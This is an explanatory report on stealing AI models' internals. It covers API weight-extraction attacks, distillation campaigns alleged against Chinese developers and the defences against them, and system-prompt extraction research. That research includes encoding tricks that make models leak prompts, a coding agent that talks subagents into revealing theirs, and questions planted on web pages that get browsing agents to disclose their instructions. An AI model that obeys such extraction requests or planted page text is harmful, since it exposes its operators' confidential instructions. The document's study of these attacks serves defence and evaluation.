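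Two models that give the same made-up answer to an obscure question may share weights or a training history. Li compared the errors of successive versions of GPT-5 and found so few in common that he inferred each version was fully retrained. Such inferences concern the development process, which providers usually keep as secret as a model's size.

### The layers behind the last one

No published attack has recovered all the weights of a frontier model through an API. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past the last layer, because the layers before it are nonlinear and the algebra that recovers the last layer can't separate their effects. Researchers had earlier reconstructed complete networks from their outputs, but those networks were small and simple, and accepted any numbers as input. Many of the older methods worked by changing an input very slightly and observing how the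 output changed. An attacker can't do this with a language model's input, because the model accepts only tokens and converts each one into a fixed vector.

Recent results on inner layers mostly assume away that obstacle. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each part of the text should influence the next step. It considers a single attention unit, or head, and an attacker who can feed it any vectors. When the input is one vector, that vector gets all the attention, so the output directly reveals one set of weights. Inputs of two vectors then yield simple equations for the others. The attacker needs on the order of d² queries and recovers the weights exactly. Real models use many heads at once, and the paper proves that different weights can then produce exactly the same outputs,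 so no number of queries can always identify the originals. Any set of weights that behaves identically might still serve a thief's purpose.

The newest result concerns feed-forward blocks, which hold a large share of a transformer's weights. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) measured how a block's output curves as its input changes slightly. Each hidden unit contributes its own pattern to that curvature, and by separating the patterns they recovered the directions of the weight vectors in the block's first layer. On small image-recognition models, the recovered directions had an average alignment with the true ones above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. A model with the reconstructed block agreed with the original on more than 92% of images. Rounding the outputs or adding noise to them made the attack less accurate, but adjusting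 the size of the measuring steps restored most of the lost accuracy.

The attack used 8,193 queries on a block whose input had only 64 numbers. The number of queries grows with the square of the input's width, so a block 4,096 wide would take about 34 million, and a large model has dozens of such blocks. More importantly, the attacker has to send vectors straight into the block and read its output, which a customer of an ordinary text API can't do. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that such access might exist where a company splits a model across machines or lets other software call its parts separately.

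Other theorists have asked whether an attacker could learn to predict a model's outputs without recovering its weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that this is possible with a manageable number of logit queries, provided the model's outputs across many prompts have a simple structure, as those of real models seem to. The proof assumes that the attacker gets more detailed outputs than most APIs return. The method is a more formal version of distillation, which competitors already attempt with text alone.

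### What the contract added

OpenAI's terms already forbade customers to discover the "underlying components" of its services when Carlini and colleagues began their work. They attacked only the models for which they had permission, checked the results with OpenAI, kept two numbers secret and deleted the data. The ban may have encouraged some of this caution, but the team may have had other reasons. Security researchers often warn a company before they publish a flaw. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, a direct competitor with its own reasons to be careful, and one member worked at OpenAI.

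The contract didn't keep the dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo secret, because Finlayson and colleagues published their estimate at about the same time. The change to the API did end the cheap attack, and it applied to every customer, whether or not they intended to obey the terms. But customers who had done nothing wrong also lost useful options and a way to check whether the provider had changed the model.

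The terms are more useful against an attack like NightVision. Billions of requests full of meaningless characters are easy to notice, and the provider can close the accounts that send them without having to prove anything in court. An attacker could spread the requests over many accounts, but would also have to hide a bill of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Li's questions give a provider much weaker grounds for alleging a breach. There are fewer than 1,500 of them, any customer might ask one, and it is doubtful whether the number of weights in a model counts as a "component" that the user has tried to discover. OpenAI could prohibit users from estimating the size of its models, but to enforce the rule it would have to work out why someone was asking about an ordinary subject such as museums.

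## Copying a model by training on its outputs

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). It lets a competitor copy much of what a model does without obtaining any of its weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for doing so with its permission. Providers' terms of service forbid customers to use the answers to build a rival. Since February 2026, Anthropic and US officials have accused a series of Chinese companies of doing that on an enormous scale. This makes distillation the best available test of whether such a ban deters anyone.

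### From a list of prompts to a trained student

Suppose a company has a passable model and wants it to write better software. Its engineers assemble prompts, thousands or millions of them, that cover the tasks they care about. They send the prompts to a stronger model and store the answers. Then they discard duplicates and badly formed answers, and check the rest where they can, for example by running the code. Finally, they train their own model on what remains, adjusting its weights so that it gives each stored answer a higher probability. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

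loss = − Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.40, the token adds 0.92 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.67, it adds only 0.40.

The name "distillation" comes from a stricter method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, in which a student model is trained to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, the student would learn from one example that the teacher gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A customer who receives only text sees one token, and would have to repeat the question many times to find out how often the others come up. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter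 for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial APIs don't expose enough information for the 2015 method. He describes what people now call distillation as training on synthetic data, meaning text written by a model.

The stronger model can also do other jobs in the student's training. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that wants tougher action against Chinese developers, describes several in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The copier can ask the teacher to find duplicates and subtle errors in a training set, or to mark the student's work during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Checking whether the student has correctly rewritten a large program in another language takes a more capable marker than checking a simple sum.

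A thief who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, including abilities the thief never thought to test, whereas a model trained on another's outputs learns only from the answers its makers collected. It therefore tends to resemble the original most on the tasks they chose. Its makers also need a model to start from and chips to train it on, but they don't have to break into anything. US companies have invested heavily in guarding their weights against intruders and disloyal staff, and none of those defences stops a customer from saving answers.

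The student can also easily fail to learn the teacher's safety behavior. It learns to refuse requests only if the collected examples contain refusals, and a company selecting useful answers has a reason to delete those examples. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), models copied without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

People were copying models by training on their outputs before chatbots. The earliest of the classical attacks cited in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) is by Tramèr and colleagues in 2016. These attacks showed that someone can train a substitute for a model by repeatedly querying its prediction API. Most early targets were image classifiers. By 2020 Krishna and colleagues had extended the method to services built on BERT, an early Google language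 model. In 2023 Birch and colleagues used a fixed question template to copy one narrow skill of ChatGPT into a much smaller model.

### How much a student learns

In *JUDGESTEALER*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well a copier can reproduce a model's judgement of other models' answers, a skill that developers use when they train new models. They had models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score answers one at a time, then used the scores to infer which of two answers each model would prefer and how it would rank a longer list. This took fewer queries, and the inferred verdicts agreed with the models' direct ones about 89% of the time.

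The student models reached accuracies of up to 73.3% at scoring, 87.0% at choosing between two answers and 71.6% at ranking. Random guessing would get half of the two-way choices right, leaving ties aside. These accuracies are the best results from many tests, and they concern a single skill. The team treated about 2,000 queries as a normal budget, which any customer could afford.

There is less evidence about general ability. CNAS cites limited tests by the research organisation Epoch AI, in which distillation meaningfully improved a model's scores on specific benchmarks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says the company's experiments produced significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected. It also says that a student can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges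 contain little about those subjects, because it learns the teacher's general way of reasoning. If so, distillation copies abilities beyond the chosen tasks. But Anthropic is describing its own experiments and has a commercial interest in the result.

Lambert is more cautious, because researchers have often seen training on a particular teacher's answers make a student worse, and using those answers well is a research problem in itself. Reinforcement learning also limits what a copier can borrow, since the student has to make its own attempts at each problem and can't use another model's instead. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power.

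### The campaigns of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies bought access from resellers that run large networks of false accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

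Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

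Google has also described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract a model's reasoning, but did not say who ran it.

In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to a news report carried by Euronext. In a September report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It also said that seven Chinese developers had tried to distil Claude since February.

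Lambert assumed that a typical exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his assumption to all the alleged campaigns, although their exchanges may have differed in length.

| Accused | Period or date of report | Exchanges alleged | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
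| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Not named (Google's report) | Reported 2026 | 100,000 prompts | 1–2.5 billion |
| Alibaba | 22 April–5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 (overlaps the row above) | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230–575 billion |

In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of silently forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude, showing them Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, and these included an engineer's live passwords for systems at large Chinese companies. Anthropic said DeepSeek had done much the same. If this is true, the people who wrote those requests lost control of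 their data to two companies, at least one of which they had never chosen to deal with.

### What outsiders can check

Only Anthropic has the logs behind most of these claims. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI supported the general accusation in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

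Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It says that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of these is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which Moonshot could have used without an account or a false name.

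Chinese developers' own papers are better evidence, but they show only that Chinese researchers train models on the output of American ones and describe it openly. They don't show that anyone used fake accounts, or that the volumes were as large as Anthropic says. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before training smaller models in the company's Qwen family. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a Qwen model further.

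Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters.

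### Whether the ban deterred anyone

If Anthropic's allegations are roughly right, the ban did not deter the accused companies. They would have broken both the rule against building competing models and the restriction on access from China. Anthropic publicly named Moonshot in February, and its later figures for the company are nearly seven times higher, even though they cover only three months. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

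CNAS found that CloseAI, a Chinese service that resells access to US models, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses. When a provider closes accounts, a business like this buys more and passes the cost on to its customers. A lawsuit would be a more serious threat, but the provider would have to find out who was behind the false accounts and sue them in a court whose judgment could be enforced against them.

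The clause may have influenced companies that never appear in such reports, because nobody counts the models that developers decided not to train. According to Lambert's Interconnects article, American academics and builders of open models worried a great deal in 2022 and 2023 about whether they could use the output of commercial models. The worry faded later in 2024, and no provider had taken action against a smaller builder by the time he wrote. OpenRouter, a US service that passes requests to many providers, lets customers limit them to models whose makers permit distillation, but only customers who want to comply have a reason to turn that setting on. The ban may therefore have had most effect on open, identifiable developers.

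### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS bases its argument on the amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model imitated worked solutions. CNAS says the volume Anthropic reported in February is orders of magnitude larger, even when divided among the three companies. But an equal third of Lambert's figure of 150 to 400 billion tokens would be only about 8 to 21 times as much, and the companies' shares were far from equal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain less text than R1's own dataset.

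Lambert thought DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect on its next model, but that MiniMax and Moonshot could have improved their models meaningfully with theirs, because his institute's Olmo 3 model had used 20 billion tokens for the same stage of training and he considered ten times that amount reasonable. He still doubted that distillation was crucial to the abilities of either company's models. He wrote this in February, before Anthropic reported much larger figures for Alibaba, but he also warned that volume is a crude measure of benefit.

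The two sides also disagree about GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). In October Anthropic said the company had tried to distil Claude while developing the model. Lambert's earlier article about it, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, was subtitled "It's really not a distillation story". Both could be right, since a company can copy a competitor's answers and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

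Measuring how much distillation helps Chinese models would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS concedes that analysts have neither the starting model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results don't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles, but that pattern could come from copying programming answers or from concentrating on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fierce market would not go to so much trouble if distillation didn't help. That is a good reason to think it does, but it doesn't show how much.

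### Defences, and what honest users lose

A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. The prompt becomes suspicious only when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, so detectors analyze traffic in bulk.

Liu and colleagues' detector turns each query into a vector that represents its meaning. It then compares a batch of incoming queries, X, with a batch of past queries from ordinary users, Y, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

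MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

If both batches come from ordinary traffic, a query in X resembles the queries in Y about as much as it resembles the others in X, so the value is close to zero. The detector compares many pairs of ordinary batches to measure how large the value gets by chance, and flags a new batch if its value exceeds the 95th percentile of those results.

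The team tested it on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, in batches of 1,500 queries. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of the ordinary batches and caught every batch made up entirely of extraction queries. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries were extraction queries, and 59% of batches in which 5% were. A reseller with many ordinary customers could keep the share that low, although a long campaign would have to get through many batches without setting off an alarm.

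After an alarm, the provider still has to work out which accounts in the batch are copying the model. An honest business that sends many similar requests, such as a firm summarising thousands of contracts, may look more like a copier than a casual user does.

Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups to block false accounts, because fraudulent users exploited these routes most often. The checks mean more delay and paperwork for students, small companies and researchers who test models for flaws. Resellers can avoid them by using API keys stolen from legitimate customers.

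Hiding a model's reasoning, as described in the first section, keeps the most valuable training material from anyone trying to copy the model. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's reasoning because it feared distillation, although some early research had depended on seeing it. Developers also lose a way to find out where the model went wrong when their product gives a wrong answer. The protection has not worked completely. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek recovered full reasoning from the references that its API returns in place of the text. Another developer tested more than 12,000 different requests to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

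The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, to make the answers less useful for training. Customers wrongly suspected of copying are less likely to notice this than any of the other defences. They may rely on the worse answers, whereas if their requests were blocked, they would know and could complain.

A dispute in June 2026 suggests how customers might react. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised Anthropic for silently changing how its new model handled questions about AI research. Anthropic soon switched to using a classifier (a program that sorts requests), as it already did for other safety subjects. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

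Providers could find more copiers if they shared what they know, because a campaign spread over several companies looks small to each of them. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud companies. According to CNAS, uncertainty about competition law slows such exchanges, as does uncertainty about the Stored Communications Act, which limits what US providers may disclose about their customers. Amazon's cloud service promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with the companies whose models they use. That promise protects people who send confidential material, but it may keep Anthropic from seeing that someone is copying Claude through Amazon. CNAS suggests that companies exchange digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts.

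On 12 October 2026 Anthropic announced that new measures had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%. The measures concentrate on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic made it harder to move reasoning between accounts, added a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* adds that the company restricts persistent abusers by capping their usage and charging them for blocked queries, and that it has turned away significant revenue.

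The percentages are Anthropic's own and can't include extraction it failed to notice. They also cover only reasoning, and a copier can still collect ordinary answers or have Claude grade a student model's work. According to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that means the share of legitimate requests blocked, the classifier could still stop up to 1,000 in every million.

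### What governments have done

The US government has treated distillation more as a national security issue than as a contract issue. On 23 April 2026 the White House's science office issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The office promised to share information with US companies and to explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

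A bill in the House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would go further. Two Republicans, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced it on 15 April. It would require the government to assess foreign extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says they could also face sanctions that block their assets and be added to the Entity List. This is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods and technology. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously on 22 April. CNAS still described it as proposed legislation in early June.

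Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened to act without a new law. He wrote on 23 July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when Chinese companies' distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft. The Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's, when Reuters asked it about the subject in November.

Adding a company to the Entity List might not cut off its access to American models. The list restricts items that fall under US export rules, and CNAS says the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat answers from an API as such items. US companies would have to screen for a listed reseller, whose reputation would suffer, but they might still be free to process its requests. CNAS therefore wants the president to use emergency economic powers to ban Americans from providing AI services to designated companies. Enforcing that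 ban would still require identifying the companies behind the false accounts. The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren titled his July 2026 article on the subject *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

### The charge of a double standard

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in its copyright dispute with the New York Times and other publishers. It told the court that training an AI model on copyrighted text is fair use, meaning that US copyright law allows it without the owner's permission. It argued that a duty to license everything would make training impossible and give foreign adversaries an advantage. Eight days later, the three security agencies published their advisory about Chinese companies that train on American models' answers. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that the US government can't consistently defend training on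 copyrighted text without permission while objecting to training on American models' answers.

The reply to this objection is that the two cases differ in how the copier got the text. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate method and calls it "illicit" only when it involves covert, unauthorised campaigns on an industrial scale, which it says typically depend on fraud. CNAS's definition also depends on unauthorised access. Fair use is a defence against copyright infringement, and it doesn't excuse opening accounts in false names or paying with stolen cards. The government can therefore hold both positions without contradicting itself in law.

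This answers only part of the objection. Suppose Anthropic had let Alibaba open an account in its own name, and Alibaba had paid its bills and then trained Qwen on Claude's answers. There would have been no fraud, but Anthropic's terms would still have forbidden the training. Anthropic could then complain only that another company had used its model's text without permission to build a competing product. Publishers make much the same complaint about AI developers, but they also claim copyright in the text. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the answers, so OpenAI would have to rely on the user's promise not to compete.

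## Getting a model to reveal its system prompt

Researchers use the term prompt extraction for recovering a hidden system prompt by querying the model that holds it. A user can sometimes do this with a single answer, whereas distillation takes thousands. *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025), a paper on defences, reports that users recovered the prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 with simple questions. Companies now go to court over such attempts, as OpenEvidence, the maker of a medical chatbot, has done. There is little doubt that extraction often works, but it is less clear how often the extracted text is genuine or how much an operator can do to prevent extraction.

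### Why the prompt can come out

An ordinary program can use a secret without being able to print it. A website can check a password, for example, although no part of its code displays one. A language model has no such separation between using text and repeating it. It can follow its system prompt only if the prompt is in its input, where it influences every token the model produces. People constantly ask models to quote, summarise and translate documents, so models are very good at copying and rewording their input, and they can do the same with a system prompt.

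Developers train models to refuse requests for their hidden instructions. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described two general weaknesses of such training. It may cover a request in plain English but not the same request in an unusual form. It also competes with helpfulness training, which rewards doing what the user asks. Jawad and Brunel add that an operator who writes "do not reveal your instructions" only adds an instruction that competes with the attacker's, and models have often followed the attacker's instead.

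### Asking for the prompt

The simplest method is to ask the model for its prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested this systematically in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) and recovered secret prompts from a wide range of models with simple text queries. Later attackers disguised the request as a translation or formatting job, claimed some authority to see the text, or worked up to the request gradually over a long conversation.

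Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, measured how much the form of a request affects whether a model reveals its system prompt. They wrote 80 system prompts for assistants in fields such as finance and healthcare, each containing confidential information, and kept the 46 that models did not disclose when asked directly. Then they asked for the same text in various formats and codes. When they requested it in one common configuration-file format, seven models leaked at least part of the prompt in 77% of cases on average, from 53% for IBM's Granite to 91% for GPT-4.1-mini. When they requested Morse code, the average was 11%.

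The team had checked that each model could produce the requested formats, so inability is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Sahu and colleagues think the models treat conversion into a configuration file as a routine task and don't recognise it as disclosure. Adding one word to a request sometimes changed the success rate substantially. The researchers chose models that answer without extended reasoning and counted even a paraphrased fragment as a leak, so these rates don't show how often a user could get a whole prompt from the best current models.

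### Inferring it from answers

An attacker can also reconstruct a prompt without asking the model for it. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues trained a model to recover text from the next-token probabilities it produced. This works because each earlier token slightly changes the next token's probabilities. An API that returns probabilities for only a few tokens, or for none, gives this method much less information.

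Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov developed a version in 2024 that needs only text. The method sends a service ordinary questions, such as "What can you help with?", and a trained model guesses the prompt from the answers. A person could do something similar with the bank's assistant. If the assistant always answers in two sentences, recommends the bank's own savings account and declines to discuss shares, its prompt probably contains those instructions.

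This method gives the gist of a prompt but rarely its wording. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested it on 150 system prompts with GPT-4o as the target. It recovered under 1% of the names, tools and rules that distinguished one prompt from another. A later method of the same kind, PRSA, recovered about 5%. Inference has an advantage for attackers because it doesn't ask for anything the model has been told to keep secret, so an instruction not to reveal the prompt shouldn't affect it. When Li and colleagues added such an instruction, both methods did slightly better.

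### How researchers judge an extraction

The strictest test is exact match, which requires the extracted text to be identical to the prompt. Substring match is slightly looser and requires the whole prompt to appear somewhere in the reply. Both give zero for a copy with one wrong word, so researchers also use graded scores. One is ROUGE-L recall:

recall = (length of the longest sequence of words that both texts share, in order) / (length of the prompt)

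The shared words need not be next to each other. Suppose the bank's seven-word prompt is "Do not mention rival banks to customers". The extraction "Do mention rival banks to customers" has six of those words in order, so it scores 0.86 even though it means the opposite. "Avoid naming competitors when clients ask" has nearly the right meaning but scores zero because it shares no words with the prompt.

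Semantic similarity deals better with paraphrase. Each text becomes a vector of its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score near 1 means the texts are about much the same thing, but it may not show whether the details match. One of Li and colleagues' test prompts describes a stock-control assistant for a warehouse. Their own attack recovered the assistant's three functions, the rule to act when stock falls below ten units, and the reply format, for a score of 0.85. Another attack got only an empty form and a message asking for a product number, but it scored 0.83, presumably because the form used the right field names.

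Li and colleagues therefore also count how many of the prompt's structural keywords appear in the extraction. This measure clearly separates the two extractions of the warehouse prompt, which score 100% and 43%. But it doesn't penalise additions. The extraction that scored 100% also lists duties concerning supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance, none of which is in the real prompt.

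A model can produce such additions because it generates likely text whether or not there is anything to copy. Many system prompts are public and resemble each other, so a model asked for hidden instructions is likely to list rules about being helpful and avoiding harm, even when no such list exists. All the measures above require the true prompt for comparison. When researchers don't have it, they usually ask the model several times in different ways and check whether the answers agree.

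### Forty-one models and a 100% success rate

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on this kind of agreement in *Just Ask*, where they reported extracting system prompts from all 41 commercial models they tried.

Their system, JustAsk, uses a coding agent, a language model that can run software and work through a task in many steps. The researchers gave it 28 techniques, half of them single questions and half plans for longer conversations. At each attempt, the agent chooses the technique s with the highest value of

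r(s) + c √(ln N / n(s))

where r(s) is the technique's success rate so far, n(s) the number of times the agent has tried it, N the total number of attempts and c a constant, √2. The second term favours techniques it has seldom tried. Suppose that after ten attempts one technique has worked three times out of five, while another has failed in its only trial. Their values are 1.56 and 2.15, so the agent tries the second one again before giving up on it.

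The idea came from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its main agent delegates work to more specialised agents, each with its own system prompt. The main agent disclosed its prompt when the researchers asked. The specialised agents refused at first, but the main agent then persuaded them to disclose theirs. The five prompts totalled 6,973 tokens and included a rule that the agent for exploring files must never change a file.

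For the larger test, Zheng and colleagues used OpenRouter to access 12 closed models, 23 open-weight models and 6 variants that others had trained further, allowing up to 20 attempts for each. A single question about the model's own guidelines was enough to get the system prompt from 33 of the 41. The closed models took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 1.3 for the variants. One of OpenAI's coding models took 11 turns.

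The researchers counted an extraction as successful if its consistency score was at least 0.7. This score averages the similarity between repeated answers to the same technique and the similarity between answers to different techniques. They chose the threshold after looking at the scores, and the lowest of the 41 was 0.715. The success rate would have been 90% at a threshold of 0.75, 73% at 0.80 and 46% at 0.85. According to the caption of the full results, the team recorded agreement between repeated attempts for 2 models and agreement between techniques for 32, but the table gives both numbers for all 41, and this discrepancy is unexplained.

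### Whether there was a prompt to extract

A more basic problem is that most of the 41 targets were bare models, not finished products. If the API caller supplies no system prompt, the model may receive only a line or two of standard text, or nothing. A provider can add hidden text, but Zheng and colleagues don't show that most of these providers did.

They also don't report a control test with an empty system prompt, which they could have done by running an open-weight model on their own computer and asking it the same questions. If its answers had agreed with each other just as well, the consistency score could not show whether a hidden prompt exists.

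It probably would have passed. The paper's worked example gives a similarity of 0.891 for two short, generic descriptions of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Any model trained to behave that way could write both without a system prompt. The researchers graded 68% of the extractions as this weak kind, with a basic identity and general guidelines, and 29% as containing specific rules. Only one, from xAI's Grok, reproduced actual prompt text.

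Eleven of the models also named the wrong developer. StepFun's Step3 named three different companies depending on the technique, and Baidu's model gave its developer as a firm called OpenCore AI. A developer that wrote a hidden prompt would presumably use its own name, so these answers probably came from training, perhaps on text generated by other companies' models. In the log for Claude Opus 4.5, the output described the model's principles but denied having a document to quote. The researchers counted this extraction as a success, although the denial may have been true.

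Zheng and colleagues did check some extractions against known prompts:

| Target | Source of the true prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| An agent within Claude Code | Decompiled from the program that users install | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Public source code | 0.87 |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | Public source code | 0.67 |

These results are good evidence that real products leak their actual prompts. The first row also shows a way to get a prompt without asking the model anything. Claude Code keeps prompts in software on the customer's own machine, and other people had already decompiled that software. Decompiling is the act that reverse-engineering clauses cover most clearly.

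In a separate experiment with known prompts, the consistency score correlated with true similarity, also at 0.94. But every case in that experiment had a prompt to leak, so the result can't show how the score behaves when there isn't one. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a known prompt, the score measures agreement and not accuracy. Their claim of 100% success is therefore best read as a finding that all 41 models describe themselves fairly consistently.

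Their other tests suggest that simply asking matters more than the elaborate search. On Claude Sonnet 4 with a known system prompt, a plain request produced text with a similarity of 0.80 to that prompt, and JustAsk reached 0.89 after ten attempts. On DeepSeek V3, an older collection of fixed requests called Raccoon scored 0.95, while JustAsk scored 0.75. JustAsk was slightly ahead on GPT-4o, the hardest of the four targets in that comparison.

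### Agents that show only their actions

Many products no longer show users everything the model writes. An agent that books a flight, for example, may show only its clicks. Its system prompt is also likely to be longer than a chatbot's because it has to describe tools and procedures. Li and colleagues found that a simple extraction attack did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to over 4,000, and worse again when the service hid everything except the final answer.

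Their own attack, ExtraHero, starts from an outline of what a typical agent's prompt contains, such as a role, a workflow, a list of tools and an output format. One model writes questions to fill a part of the outline. A second reads the answers, updates the reconstruction and notes what is still missing. An evaluator tracks how many new words each round adds:

gain = (new distinct words in this round) / (distinct words in the previous reconstruction)

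If a round adds 20 new words to a reconstruction that had 200 distinct words, the gain is 0.10. The search for a part of the prompt ends when the gain stays below a threshold (0.15 worked best) and the second model's requests remain much the same. If the requests stay the same but many new words appear, the evaluator treats the new text as probably invented and restarts the search.

On the 150 chatbot prompts, ExtraHero reached an average similarity of 0.75 and recovered 31% of the structural keywords. The best results among five earlier attacks were 0.63 and 20%.

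The researchers then attacked six GPT-4o agents that operate phones, web browsers and desktop computers. They placed their questions as visible text on a web page. Each agent read the page and typed its reply into a text field, where the researchers could read it and prepare the next question.

| Agent | Platform | Similarity | Structural keywords recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 0.82 | 77% |
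| AppAgent | Phone | 0.83 | 33% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 0.86 | 27% |
| SeeAct | Web | 0.78 | 4% |
| Agent-S | Desktop | 0.87 | 35% |
| UFO | Desktop | 0.79 | 17% |

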